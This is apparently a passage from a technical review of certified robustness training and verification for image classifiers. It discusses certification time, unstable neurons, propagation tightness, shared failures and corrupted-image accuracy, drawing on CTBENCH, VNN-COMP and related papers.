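Kaulen and colleagues report that certification time on CIFAR-10 fell more than tenfold, but their own figures give a six- to sevenfold reduction. Lowering the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image can't reduce the total more than tenfold, because an image that used the full 1,000 seconds now uses 100, and one that needed 20 seconds still needs 20.

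The time was also spread unevenly across images. Of MTL-IBP's 1,311 hours, 1,104 came after the first 100 seconds on an image, an average of 110 hours for each of the ten networks on the front. One image can account for at most 900 of those seconds, so on average at least 4.4% of the images ran past 100 seconds. The other 21 hours per network would be enough for at most 7.5% of the images to reach 100 seconds. So 84% of the verification time went to between 4.4% and 7.5% of the images.

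Longer time limits raised certified accuracy, but they mostly moved the whole front in the same direction and rarely changed which configurations were on it. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend short timeouts for finding good configurations, but accept that papers need long ones for the strongest final figures. A researcher could verify the whole front with a limit of 100 seconds per image, then use a 1,000-second limit only for the few networks that will appear in the paper.

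The experiment tested short timeouts under favourable conditions. All the networks had reached the front because incomplete verifiers could already certify many of their images. CTBENCH's MTL-IBP network, which relies on MN-BaB for almost two thirds of its certified images, might lose much more certified accuracy under a short limit. Kaulen and colleagues also compared timeouts within each method's front for a single architecture, so a limit that works there may be unfair to larger networks.

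New results from the same group suggest that this could matter. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes six MTL-IBP networks used as the basis for one of the competition's benchmarks. αβ-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Setting | Network | Natural accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Timeouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
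| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

The CNN7 network for 2/255 has higher natural and certified accuracy than any network on the earlier fronts at that radius. It is also hard to verify. Its 658 timeouts alone took at least 183 hours, while an average MTL-IBP network on the earlier front took 132 hours in total.

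At the same radius, the wide network is 5.76 points behind in certified accuracy, but it has more than twice as many timeouts. If αβ-CROWN could prove robustness for every image that timed out, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%. The time limit could therefore determine which network scores higher. This does not show that the wide network is more robust, because many of the images that timed out may be vulnerable.

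### The case for cheap verification

Kaulen and colleagues want research on IBP-based methods to aim for verification that takes little computation, instead of certifying a few more images with ever longer timeouts. One reason they give is that fair comparisons now require so much computation that groups without large computing clusters may be shut out. They also argue that long timeouts add little to a comparison, since much shorter ones were enough to distinguish the methods. When it describes the benchmark built on the six networks, the competition report adds that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees within a reasonable budget. Kaulen proposed that benchmark, so this argument comes from the same group and is not independent support.

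A good argument against favoring networks that are quick to certify is that a network's robustness on an image doesn't depend on how long the proof takes. Longer timeouts bring certified accuracy closer to true robust accuracy, and proofs get faster as verifiers improve. De Palma and colleagues note that early verifiers could handle only networks with hundreds of neurons, while later ones reached networks the size of VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier. If researchers had selected only networks that verifiers of the time could handle quickly, they might have rejected robust networks that later tools could certify.

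Networks that can be certified with little compute usually have lower natural accuracy, as De Palma and colleagues point out. In CTBENCH at 2/255, the IBP network is the best of the six under interval bounds, but its natural accuracy is 67.49%, compared with 78.82% for MTL-IBP. A rule that allowed only interval bounds would push researchers back towards such networks. Kaulen and colleagues do not propose anything so strict, and a limit of 100 seconds still allows a great deal of branch and bound.

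How much certification time matters depends largely on what the certificates are for. Each certificate covers only one image and slightly altered versions of it, so certifying 10,000 test images does not certify the next photograph. Someone who only wants to choose between networks needs to run the test just once and can wait for the results. They can also certify a random sample of 1,000 images, which would cut 132 hours to about 13 but give a less precise estimate.

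For a system that needs a certificate for every new image, verification that takes 47 seconds on an H100 for an average image and 1,000 seconds for a difficult one would be impractical. If there were time only for interval bounds, CTBENCH's MTL-IBP network could be certified on 0.62% of images and its IBP network on 54.22%. IBP, the older method, is far better for this use, although its certified accuracy in the usual results table is more than eight points lower.

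### Ways to report time

The total time is the easiest figure to report but also the easiest to misread, because it depends on how many networks are certified. On Tiny ImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues spent 408 hours certifying the nine networks on the IBP front and 208 hours certifying the two on the MTL-IBP front. MTL-IBP took about half as long in total but more than twice as long per image.

An average per image removes that problem but depends heavily on the timeout. At 2/255, the average for MTL-IBP on the standard CNN7 falls from 47 seconds to about 7.5 when the timeout is cut from 1,000 seconds to 100. Kaulen and colleagues verified wide CNN7 networks with a timeout of 300 seconds, and the average for MTL-IBP was 14 seconds. Because the timeouts differ, comparing this average with the 47 seconds for the standard CNN7 doesn't show whether wide networks are easier to verify.

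Averages also hide how the time is distributed. Suppose a verifier takes one second on 95% of the images for one network and times out after 1,000 seconds on the rest. For a second network, it takes 51 seconds on every image. Both average about 51 seconds, but with a ten-second limit the verifier would lose no proofs on the first network and all of them on the second.

A short average certification time can include a lot of startup time. The competition's organisers measured each tool's startup time by running it on trivial networks, and αβ-CROWN took 5.6 seconds. Starting it afresh for each of 10,000 images would add more than 15 hours. Ladner and colleagues adjust the tools' time limits for this overhead.

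Average certification time is more informative when reported with the certified accuracy achieved. A table in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) reports both for several verifiers on one MNIST network, with a limit of 200 seconds for the three verifiers below. Certified accuracy on this network can be at most 76.5%, so the gap between that bound and a verifier's result is the most it could still gain.

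| Verifier | Certified accuracy (%) | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 71.0 | 3.53 |
| GCP-CROWN | 70.5 | 7.34 |
| BICCOS, the paper's new verifier | 75.5 | 13.38 |

BICCOS certifies 4.5 points more than β-CROWN but takes almost four times as long. GCP-CROWN certifies less than β-CROWN and takes longer. The same table lists a fourth verifier, ERAN, with 44.5% certified and an average time of 135.9 seconds. ERAN's timeout is undocumented, so a reader cannot tell how much of that average comes from long proofs and how much from failed attempts.

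The share of timeouts, as in the table of six MTL-IBP networks, shows how much certified accuracy could still rise with more time. It does not distinguish a network whose proofs take one second from one whose proofs take 900 seconds. The competition's scoring has the same limitation, because a tool gets ten points for a correct answer within the limit, however fast, and none for a timeout. The team behind one benchmark set short limits to reward fast verification, because a single proof can otherwise take days.

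A plot of certified accuracy against time per image gives the most information. Ladner and colleagues use a similar plot, called a cactus plot, to show how many problems each tool solves as the time limit grows. For certified training, an evaluator would record how long each successful proof took, then draw a curve for each network showing how many proofs finished within each time limit up to 1,000 seconds. IBP's curve would start high and stay nearly flat, while MTL-IBP's would start near zero and end higher. The point where they cross would show the time per image beyond which MTL-IBP certifies more images than IBP.

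Plotting certified accuracy against the time limit requires no extra computation, because one run with the longest limit provides the data for all shorter ones. If there is no room for a plot, a table can list certified accuracy after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds. The times still depend on the GPU, the verifier and its settings, so a fair comparison must keep all three the same for every network.

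## Unstable neurons as a measure of how hard a network is to verify

A neuron is unstable if its ReLU can receive both negative and positive inputs within the perturbation radius. Unlike certification time, the number of unstable neurons depends mostly on the network, and researchers can estimate it without running a complete verifier. Training that greatly reduces this number has made proofs several times faster. Smaller differences in the number are a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, and among certified training methods, networks with more unstable neurons tend to have higher certified accuracy.

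### How an unstable neuron complicates a proof

For each ReLU, a verifier computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on its input over all allowed perturbations. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU always passes its input unchanged. If u ≤ 0, it always outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat it as a linear function. The neuron is unstable if l < 0 < u.

Suppose a neuron's input is z = 2x1 − x2, and the pixels x1 and x2 are 0.3 and 0.5 in the clean image, so z = 0.1. At radius 0.1, a perturbation can change z by up to 0.3 in either direction, so l = −0.2 and u = 0.4, and the neuron is unstable. At radius 0.02, z stays between 0.04 and 0.16, so the neuron is stable. The number of unstable neurons therefore varies with the image and the radius, and studies report averages over many images.

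Of the two straight lines that CROWN draws around an unstable ReLU, the upper one runs from zero output at l to an output of u at u. When z = 0, the true output is 0, but the upper line allows an output of

−u · l / (u − l),

which is about 0.13 in the example. A stable ReLU is already linear, so it adds no such error. The errors from many unstable neurons build up from layer to layer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Linearity Grafting*, note that too many of them can make the bounds useless and leave a network with no certified images at all.

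Branch and bound removes this error by splitting on the sign of z. Each split can double the number of cases, so k unstable neurons can produce up to 2^k cases. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable. Many studies report unstable neurons as a percentage, which doesn't account for the size of the network. A network with a lower percentage can have more unstable neurons, since 2% of 100,000 is 2,000 and 5% of 10,000 is 500.

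Verifiers usually stay far below this worst case because tight bounds let them discard many branches early. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) uses the constraints from each split to tighten bounds throughout the network. In some cases, this cut the number of subproblems by 96% without changing the network.

### Estimates from below and above

Computing the exact share of unstable neurons is NP-complete, so Mao and colleagues estimate it. They add random noise to an image 50 times and record which ReLUs switch on or off. The noise comes from a normal distribution clipped to the allowed range, which puts about a third of the pixel changes exactly at the limit. Every switch they observe is real, so this estimate can be too low but never too high. For an upper bound, they count the neurons whose IBP interval contains both negative and positive values. These are their results for CIFAR-10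 at 2/255:

| Training method | Unstable neurons, sampling (%) | Unstable neurons, IBP (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97 | 1.26 | 55.99 |
| TAPS | 1.00 | 1.68 | 61.27 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16 | 1.69 | 57.11 |
| STAPS | 1.32 | 2.64 | 64.21 |
| SABR | 1.37 | 2.82 | 63.61 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53 | 3.42 | 64.41 |

The methods rank in the same order under both estimates. IBP training certainly leaves fewer unstable neurons than STAPS, SABR or MTL-IBP, because its upper estimate is below their lower ones. Many of the other ranges overlap. MTL-IBP's true share of unstable neurons could be from 1.53% to 3.42%.

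Random sampling would miss many unstable neurons because random noise rarely pushes all the pixels in the most harmful direction at once. For example, a neuron in a 3 × 3 filter on a colour image might add up 27 pixel values with equal weights. The worst perturbation moves its input by 27ε, but the largest shift among 50 random samples is typically only about 8ε.

IBP has the opposite problem, since its ranges can be too wide. In an example adapted from Xiao and colleagues, x lies between 0 and 1, and two neurons compute 2 + x and 2 − x. A third neuron adds their outputs and subtracts 3.5, so its input is always 0.5. IBP gives a range from −0.5 to 1.5, which includes zero, so it counts this stable neuron as unstable.

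This overcounting gets worse with depth. On a small MNIST network, Xiao and colleagues compared plain interval arithmetic with an exact verifier, which uses tighter bounds. Both gave the same number of unstable neurons in the first layer, but interval arithmetic gave 1.7% more in the second and 120% more in the third. The total was only 15% higher because most of the unstable neurons were in the earlier layers.

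### Loss fragmentation

Mao and colleagues use the share of unstable neurons to measure loss fragmentation. A ReLU network is linear as long as no ReLU switches. Each switch usually starts a new linear piece with a different gradient, so many unstable neurons break the loss around an image into many pieces. An attack that follows the gradient can then go in the wrong direction, and a complete verifier has more pieces to handle.

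On MNIST, adversarial and certified training both left far fewer unstable neurons than ordinary training, even though IBP, a certified training method, uses no attacks. With training and testing at radius 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many unstable neurons as the network trained with EDAC, the adversarial training variant in CTBENCH. The two have similar adversarial accuracy, but the verifier certified 98.26% of images for IBP and none of the ten it tried for EDAC. Here the number of unstable neurons reflects a large difference in verifiability that does not show up in adversarial accuracy. The factor of three is approximate because the counts come from sampling, which may miss a different share of unstable neurons in each network.

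Training at a larger radius did not always reduce fragmentation further. Certified training commonly uses weak single-step attacks, which often work about as well as stronger ones. Mao and colleagues see the smoother loss of certified networks as consistent with this.

### Why fewer is not always better

The number of unstable neurons would be a bad score for comparing certified training methods. At 2/255, MTL-IBP has the most unstable neurons and the highest certified accuracy, while IBP has the fewest and the lowest certified accuracy. Across the six methods, Spearman's rank correlation between the share of unstable neurons and certified accuracy is 0.89, so ranking methods by fewest unstable neurons would almost reverse the ranking by certified accuracy. It would also give the best score to a network whose ReLUs are always off, even though that network gives the same answer for every image.

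The number of unstable neurons might still predict how long certification takes. Across the same six networks, the IBP estimate and the certification times from CTBENCH have a rank correlation of 0.66. With only six networks, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about one time in eleven. The STAPS network has slightly fewer unstable neurons than the SABR network by both estimates, yet certifying it took almost twice as long. Higher natural accuracy also adds to the total time, because a verifier can skip misclassified images.

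Unstable neurons are more closely related to how much a network depends on complete verification. The IBP estimate has a correlation of 0.89 with the certified accuracy that MN-BaB adds after the incomplete verifiers. Mao and colleagues also note that the gap between the two estimates is larger for the newer methods.

### Training for stability

Xiao and colleagues tried to reduce the number of unstable neurons directly. They added a penalty to the training loss for each ReLU:

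−tanh(1 + u · l).

If u and l have the same sign, their product is positive and the penalty is between −1 and −0.76. If the signs differ, the product is negative and the penalty rises towards 1. The penalty is −0.73 for a range from −0.2 to 0.4 and 0.995 for a range from −2 to 2. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, so the penalty covers every unstable neuron but also some stable ones.

Xiao and colleagues trained small networks on PGD attacks, with and without the penalty. The control networks already had L1 regularisation, and the group had removed very small weights and rarely switching ReLUs from them. The verifier turned each problem into a mixed-integer program, with a binary variable for every unstable ReLU, and had 120 seconds per image to solve it. The table gives results without and with the penalty.

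| Setting | Unstable neurons | Natural accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Solving time (s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 278.2 → 101.0 | 98.94 → 98.68 | 91.58 → 94.33 | 6.43 → 0.49 | 13.1 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 198.3 → 108.4 | 98.40 → 98.10 | 86.45 → 89.79 | 9.41 → 1.13 | 8.3 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 160.9 → 101.5 | 97.75 → 97.33 | 77.99 → 80.68 | 11.80 → 2.78 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360.0 → 234.3 | 64.64 → 61.12 | 45.53 → 45.93 | 21.75 → 13.50 | 1.6 |
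| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 665.9 → 54.2 | 50.69 → 40.45 | 7.09 → 20.27 | 82.91 → 22.33 | 3.7 |

The penalty made proofs faster and raised certified accuracy in every setting. However, the speed-ups cover only the time spent solving the mixed-integer program. The verifier must first compute the bounds and build the program, which took about five seconds per image for the penalised network on MNIST at 0.1. When this step is included, the speed-up falls from 13.1× to 2.9× on MNIST at 0.1 and from 1.6× to 1.3× on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

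On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy nearly tripled, but natural accuracy fell by ten points and adversarial accuracy fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. The verifier also found adversarial perturbations that PGD had missed, so the penalised network's true robust accuracy is between 20.27% and 22.74%. The control network's is between 7.09% and 31.28%, so it could be more robust even though far fewer of its images were proved robust. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons.

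Their results also show that the count leaves out much of what makes a proof slow. In an earlier step on MNIST, removing very small weights barely changed the number of unstable neurons, from 505.3 to 502.7, but cut solving time from 21.99 to 11.71 seconds. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a larger network with 246.5 unstable neurons took 20.14 seconds per image, slightly less than the small network, which had 54.2. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some problems took a long time despite having few unstable neurons, and leave the cause as an open question.

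### Replacing unstable neurons with linear ones

Chen and colleagues found another way to remove unstable neurons from an adversarially trained network, which they call linearity grafting. They rank neurons by how often they are unstable and how much they affect the output, then replace the ReLU in unstable but unimportant neurons with a linear function a · z + b. Further training adjusts a and b. A replaced neuron needs no splitting or relaxation, but unlike a neuron that is always off, it can still carry information.

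Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, instead favour those unstable neurons with a wide input range and a large weight to the next layer, because these should contribute most to the error in the bounds. In some experiments they also use a "slope loss", a penalty that pushes neurons towards being always on or always off. They report five metrics for most of their networks: natural, adversarial and certified accuracy, the share of unstable neurons, and average verification time. They measure certified accuracy on 1,000 test images, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. The average verification time excludes images that the network misclassifies or that PGD breaks.

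In many of their comparisons, fewer unstable neurons go with higher certified accuracy and faster proofs. The table shows three pairs where this fails.

| Setting | Neurons chosen by, penalty | Natural (%) | Adversarial (%) | Certified (%) | Unstable (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Chen and colleagues, slope loss | 75.37 | 60.52 | 45.40 | 4.60 | 76.03 |
| | Han and Kim, penalty of Xiao and colleagues | 71.55 | 56.71 | 49.70 | 5.83 | 37.95 |
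| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Chen and colleagues, none | 58.87 | 31.34 | 4.70 | 12.35 | 257.59 |
| | Han and Kim, none | 52.89 | 29.51 | 15.70 | 14.27 | 126.69 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Chen and colleagues, penalty of Xiao and colleagues | 99.30 | 97.70 | 95.30 | 5.05 | 5.84 |
| | Han and Kim, slope loss | 97.65 | 86.65 | 81.80 | 0.25 | 14.34 |

In both CIFAR-10 pairs, the network with more unstable neurons has higher certified accuracy and takes about half as long to verify. The pair at 2/255 is better evidence, because Han and Kim took the first result at 8/255 from the earlier paper instead of training the network themselves. On MNIST, their own network has a twentieth as many unstable neurons but does worse on all four other metrics.

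Han and Kim also compared grafting with certified training on a small four-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Training | Natural (%) | Adversarial (%) | Certified (%) | Unstable (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 61.47 | 51.78 | 49.50 | 1.45 | 4.45 |
| MTL-IBP | 71.52 | 62.01 | 57.00 | 7.43 | 17.32 |
| CTBENCH | 70.99 | 61.06 | 58.30 | 5.71 | 6.86 |
| Grafting, without slope loss | 73.16 | 57.17 | 51.60 | 5.08 | 29.44 |

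The grafted network has the highest natural accuracy, the MTL-IBP network has the highest adversarial accuracy, and the CTBENCH network has the highest certified accuracy. The IBP network has the fewest unstable neurons and the shortest verification time. The grafted network has fewer unstable neurons than the MTL-IBP network but takes 1.7 times as long to verify.

Some of the verification times are hard to interpret. A seven-layer network that Han and Kim trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 has 73.98% adversarial and 1.5% certified accuracy, so almost every proof failed. The average time is only 121.61 seconds out of an allowed 300, so the verifier apparently stopped early on many images. Grafting with the method of Chen and colleagues cut this network's share of unstable neurons from 17.75% to 5.99% and raised certified accuracy to 35.30%, yet the average time rose to 135.17 seconds.

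### The number of neurons and the size of their errors

Han and Kim argue that the errors in the bounds matter more than the number of unstable neurons. A neuron with an input range from −0.02 to 0.04 adds a tenth of the error of one with a range from −0.2 to 0.4, but each counts as one unstable neuron. But one of their tests gives this explanation little support. Certified accuracy was 52.00% after grafting the neurons with the highest scores for weight and range, and 51.70% after grafting those with the lowest, a difference of three images.

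Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, provides clearer evidence, although the networks are not image classifiers. They approximate mathematical functions so that a solver can search for the lowest output, and every unstable neuron again needs a yes-or-no variable. In one experiment, the networks had five hidden layers of 50 neurons:

| Training penalty | Unstable neurons | Solving time (s) |
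|---|---|---|
| none | 249.9 | over 1,800 |
| penalty of Xiao and colleagues | 246.8 | over 1,800 |
| distance from stability | 107.7 | 25.64 |
| looseness of the relaxation | 250.0 | 20.54 |
| looseness of the relaxation and width of the bounds | 87.6 | 0.52 |

All penalties in this table have the same weight. Penalising the looseness of the relaxation left every neuron unstable but still made the problem solvable in about 20 seconds, slightly faster than when more than half of the neurons were stabilised. The best result combined tighter bounds with fewer unstable neurons, so the number of unstable neurons explains only part of the difficulty.

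Tsay suggests that the penalty of Xiao and colleagues did badly because its gradient is weak. The tanh function is almost flat when u · l is strongly negative, so the penalty does little to stabilise neurons with very wide ranges. The distance penalty instead uses the smaller of |l| and u, so its gradient doesn't shrink as the range widens.

### Networks without ReLUs

The definition of an unstable neuron relies on the ReLU having two linear parts. Other activation functions, such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, are curved on both sides of zero, so a neuron that uses one needs a relaxation even if its input never changes sign, and splitting at zero does not make it linear. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are hard to extend to networks with such activations, but defend the measure on the grounds that ReLU networks dominate certified training.

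Han and Kim reported accuracies and times for grafting on sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent networks, but no share of unstable neurons. Their adversarially trained sigmoid network had 41.5% certified accuracy and took 1.32 seconds to verify on average. The ReLU version of the same architecture had 36.7% certified accuracy and took 133.64 seconds, though its natural accuracy was higher, at 80.13% against 62.39%. The two networks can be compared on verification time and certified accuracy, but not on the number of unstable neurons, which exists only for the ReLU network.

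## Active neurons, bound tightness, shared failures and corrupted images

Besides unstable neurons, Mao and colleagues measured how many neurons are active in the CTBENCH networks, how tight the interval bounds are, which images the networks fail on, and how well they classify corrupted images. Of these, only bound tightness follows certified accuracy closely, and only at small radii. The networks mostly fail on the same images, so their ranking depends on a limited part of the test set. Other researchers have tested certified networks against several kinds of perturbation at once and found that some with good certified accuracy do very badly. Researchers have also questioned whether certificates make a system secure.

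### Active neurons

A ReLU neuron is active on an image if its output is above zero. Mao and colleagues define model utilisation as the share of neurons active on an unperturbed image. With ordinary training, utilisation is 42.99% on MNIST and 35.79% on CIFAR-10.

Inactive neurons make proofs easier because a neuron that stays off for every allowed perturbation adds nothing to the width of the bounds. IBP training therefore switches many neurons off. Shi and colleagues considered this harmful. A neuron that is off for every image contributes nothing to the prediction, and its gradient is zero, so training rarely switches it on again.

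The MNIST results at radius 0.1 contradict this belief. TAPS and MTL-IBP leave fewer neurons active than IBP, yet both have higher natural and certified accuracy. TAPS has a solid lead in certified accuracy, with 98.50% against IBP's 98.25% over three seeds and standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.03. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is only 0.06 points higher than IBP's, about one standard deviation, but its natural accuracy is 0.30 points higher.

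Low utilisation does not necessarily mean wasted capacity, because utilisation is an average over images. A utilisation of 20% could mean that the same fifth of the neurons is active for every image and the rest are dead, or that each neuron is active for a fifth of the images, so every neuron is used.

At radius 0.3, TAPS and MTL-IBP keep more neurons active than IBP. Mao and colleagues suggest that adapting neuron utilisation to the radius could be crucial for robustness, but the accuracies hardly support this. Average certified accuracy at 0.3 is 93.82% for both IBP and MTL-IBP, and 93.90% for TAPS. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified training methods kept more neurons active at the larger radius than at the smaller one. Utilisation therefore neither explains nor predicts certified accuracy. Shi and colleagues came closest to a causal test by adding a regulariser to keep neurons active,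 but they measured its benefit together with that of a new initialisation.

### Propagation tightness

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced propagation tightness, the width of the best possible interval for an output divided by the width of the interval IBP computes. A value of 1 means IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means its bounds are far too wide.

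Suppose a network without ReLUs computes h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2, then adds them to get y = 2 · x1. If each input can change by ε, y can change by at most 2ε. IBP allows a change of 2ε in h1 and another 2ε in h2, so it allows 4ε in y, and the tightness is 0.5. For two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂, each output's tightness is

τ = (|W₂W₁| ε) / (|W₂| |W₁| ε),

where the bars make every entry positive and ε is a vector with the same radius for every input. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, so positive and negative contributions can no longer cancel.

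Tightness can reach 1 only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. With ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, this condition would let training freely choose only 19 of the 100 signs in the combined weight matrix. Networks with tight bounds can therefore represent fewer functions, which helps explain their low natural accuracy.

For ReLU networks, the measurement assumes that perturbations are very small and that each ReLU stays in the state it has on the clean image. On a small MNIST network, this approximation differed from the exact value by 2.2% at radius 0.1.

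In CTBENCH, the tighter a certified method's bounds, the lower its certified accuracy on MNIST at 0.1 and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Averaging certified accuracy over three seeds leaves the CIFAR-10 order unchanged but moves SABR from behind STAPS to ahead of it on MNIST. At the larger radii, 0.3 and 8/255, Mao and colleagues found no clear relation, and networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy.

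Even the perfect relation on CIFAR-10 depends on the verifier. With interval bounds alone, the ranking of the six networks reverses, and the network with the tightest bounds has the highest certified accuracy. Loose bounds accompany high certified accuracy only when a complete verifier can compensate for them. They also don't guarantee high certified accuracy, since adversarially trained networks have the loosest bounds and almost no certified accuracy.

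The paper on tightness gives results for a smaller, four-layer network on CIFAR-10. COLT is a certified training method that uses no interval bounds, and IBP-R uses them only as a weak regulariser. Each cell gives the result at 2/255, then at 8/255.

| Method | Tightness | Natural accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 / 0.007 | 81.2 / 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 / 0.057 | 78.4 / 51.7 | 60.7 / 26.7 |
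| IBP-R | 0.033 / 0.124 | 78.2 / 51.4 | 62.0 / 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 / 0.950 | 75.6 / 48.2 | 57.7 / 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 / 0.977 | 63.0 / 42.2 | 51.3 / 31.0 |

Natural accuracy falls with each step towards tighter bounds at radii of both 2/255 and 8/255. Certified accuracy mostly falls with tightness at the smaller radius but mostly rises at the larger one. In a further experiment on a three-layer network, the regularisation that produces tight bounds lowered certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255) and raised it from 0.01 (about 2.6/255).

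There is also some evidence about cause from the paper on tightness, in which Mao and colleagues varied SABR's λ with the radius ε fixed at 2/255. As the box that training propagated shrank, tightness dropped sharply, and natural and certified accuracy both rose until tightness fell below 0.5. Tightness depended mainly on the size of this box, λε, and much less on ε itself, so it partly reflects how the trade-off parameter λ was set. Changing λ also alters the training loss in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of tightness, but it does support the view that IBP training regularises more than small radii require.

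Results for wider networks fit this explanation. Widening CNN7 lowered tightness after IBP training but raised certified accuracy in most settings. Doubling the width, for example, raised SABR's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 62.84% to 63.28%. The paper reports an improvement in every setting, but its table shows IBP falling from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255.

### Shared failures

For each test image, Mao and colleagues counted how many of the six certified CTBENCH networks have a certificate for it. They compared these counts with the counts expected if the networks failed independently. On MNIST at 0.3, average certified accuracy is 93.81%, so independent networks would all succeed on 0.9381⁶, or about 68%, of the images. The expected counts are in brackets.

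| Setting | Certified for no network | Certified for one to five | Certified for all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 93 (0) | 164 (938) | 9,743 (9,062) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 452 (0) | 368 (3,184) | 9,180 (6,816) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2,350 (35) | 3,339 (9,458) | 4,311 (507) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5,206 (766) | 2,526 (9,216) | 2,268 (18) |

The networks' failures were unlikely to be independent, since some digits are badly written and every network will struggle with them. But misclassification explains only a minority of the shared failures on MNIST at 0.3. The MTL-IBP network misclassifies 126 clean images, so at least 326 of the 452 shared failures are images that it classifies correctly but no network can certify. On the IBP network, the attack and the verifier left only 50 images undecided, so the network itself fails on at least 402 of the 452, and a weak verifier is not the main cause.

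Networks with different architectures also fail on many of the same images. At this radius, a five-layer IBP network fails on 771 images and the CNN7 version on 620. They share 526 of these failures, compared with the 48 expected if the failures were independent. Mao and colleagues infer that each image has an intrinsic difficulty, and suggest curriculum learning, which orders training examples from easy to hard. But all of these networks were trained on the same data with some form of interval bounds, so part of the overlap could come from the training method instead of the images.

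Only the disputed images in the middle column affect the ranking, because the others add the same amount to every network's score. On MNIST at 0.3, TAPS has the highest certified accuracy, at 93.95%, and STAPS the lowest, at 93.64%. TAPS certifies 215 of the 368 disputed images and STAPS certifies 184. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP certifies a little over three fifths of the 3,339 disputed images and IBP about two fifths.

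Shared failures also make comparisons more precise than the size of the test set suggests, because the sampling error of the difference between two networks depends only on the images where they disagree. For TAPS and STAPS, the standard error of the difference is at most about 19 images, compared with 34 if their failures were independent. The observed difference of 31 images is still too small to be convincing, especially since training with another seed can change the result.

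### Corrupted images

MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C contain test images with corruptions such as blur, noise and changed brightness. None of the CTBENCH networks were trained on these corruptions. Mao and colleagues score each network by dividing its accuracy on corrupted images by its natural accuracy.

Certified training did better than ordinary training on most of the 15 corruptions in MNIST-C. The benefits were largest for local changes, such as blur, noise and pixelation. Brightness was the clear exception, and both adversarial and certified training also did poorly when contrast changed. Certified training helped most on images reduced to their edges, while adversarial training did better on images with an added stripe. The results on CIFAR-10-C were similar.

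According to Mao and colleagues, the pattern arises because training protects a small neighbourhood of each image, and a global change moves the image far outside it. Brightening a photograph by a tenth of the full scale changes every pixel by 25.5/255, more than three times the radius of 8/255. On MNIST with a radius of 0.3, a certificate already covers brightening of up to 0.3, so any large loss of accuracy there must come from stronger changes.

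The score can mislead on CIFAR-10, because dividing by natural accuracy favours networks whose natural accuracy is low. The IBP network for 8/255 classifies 48.51% of clean images correctly, and an ordinarily trained CNN7 classifies 91.27%. Even if corruption did not lower the IBP network's accuracy, the ordinary network would classify more corrupted images correctly as long as it kept at least 54% of its natural accuracy. On MNIST, all the networks have natural accuracies near 99%, so the ratio compares them fairly.

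The ranking by certified accuracy did not correlate strongly with the ranking on corrupted images, and the training radius rarely mattered much. Anyone who expects blurred or noisy input therefore has to test on such images directly.

### Guarantees against several kinds of perturbation

A certificate covers a region around an image, defined by a radius in the L∞, L2 or L1 norm. The norm determines the region's shape. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. On CIFAR-10, the regions given by an L2 radius of 0.5 and an L∞ radius of 8/255 overlap, but neither contains the other. Changing a single value by half the full scale stays within the L2 radius but exceeds the L∞ radius. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the L∞ radius but gives an L2 distance of 1.74, which is outside the L2 region.

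Union certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness in all three regions. It can't exceed the lowest certified accuracy for any one region, but it can be much lower. For example, if a network has 60% certified accuracy under each of two norms, its union certified accuracy over those two is between 20% and 60%, depending on how many images fail under both.

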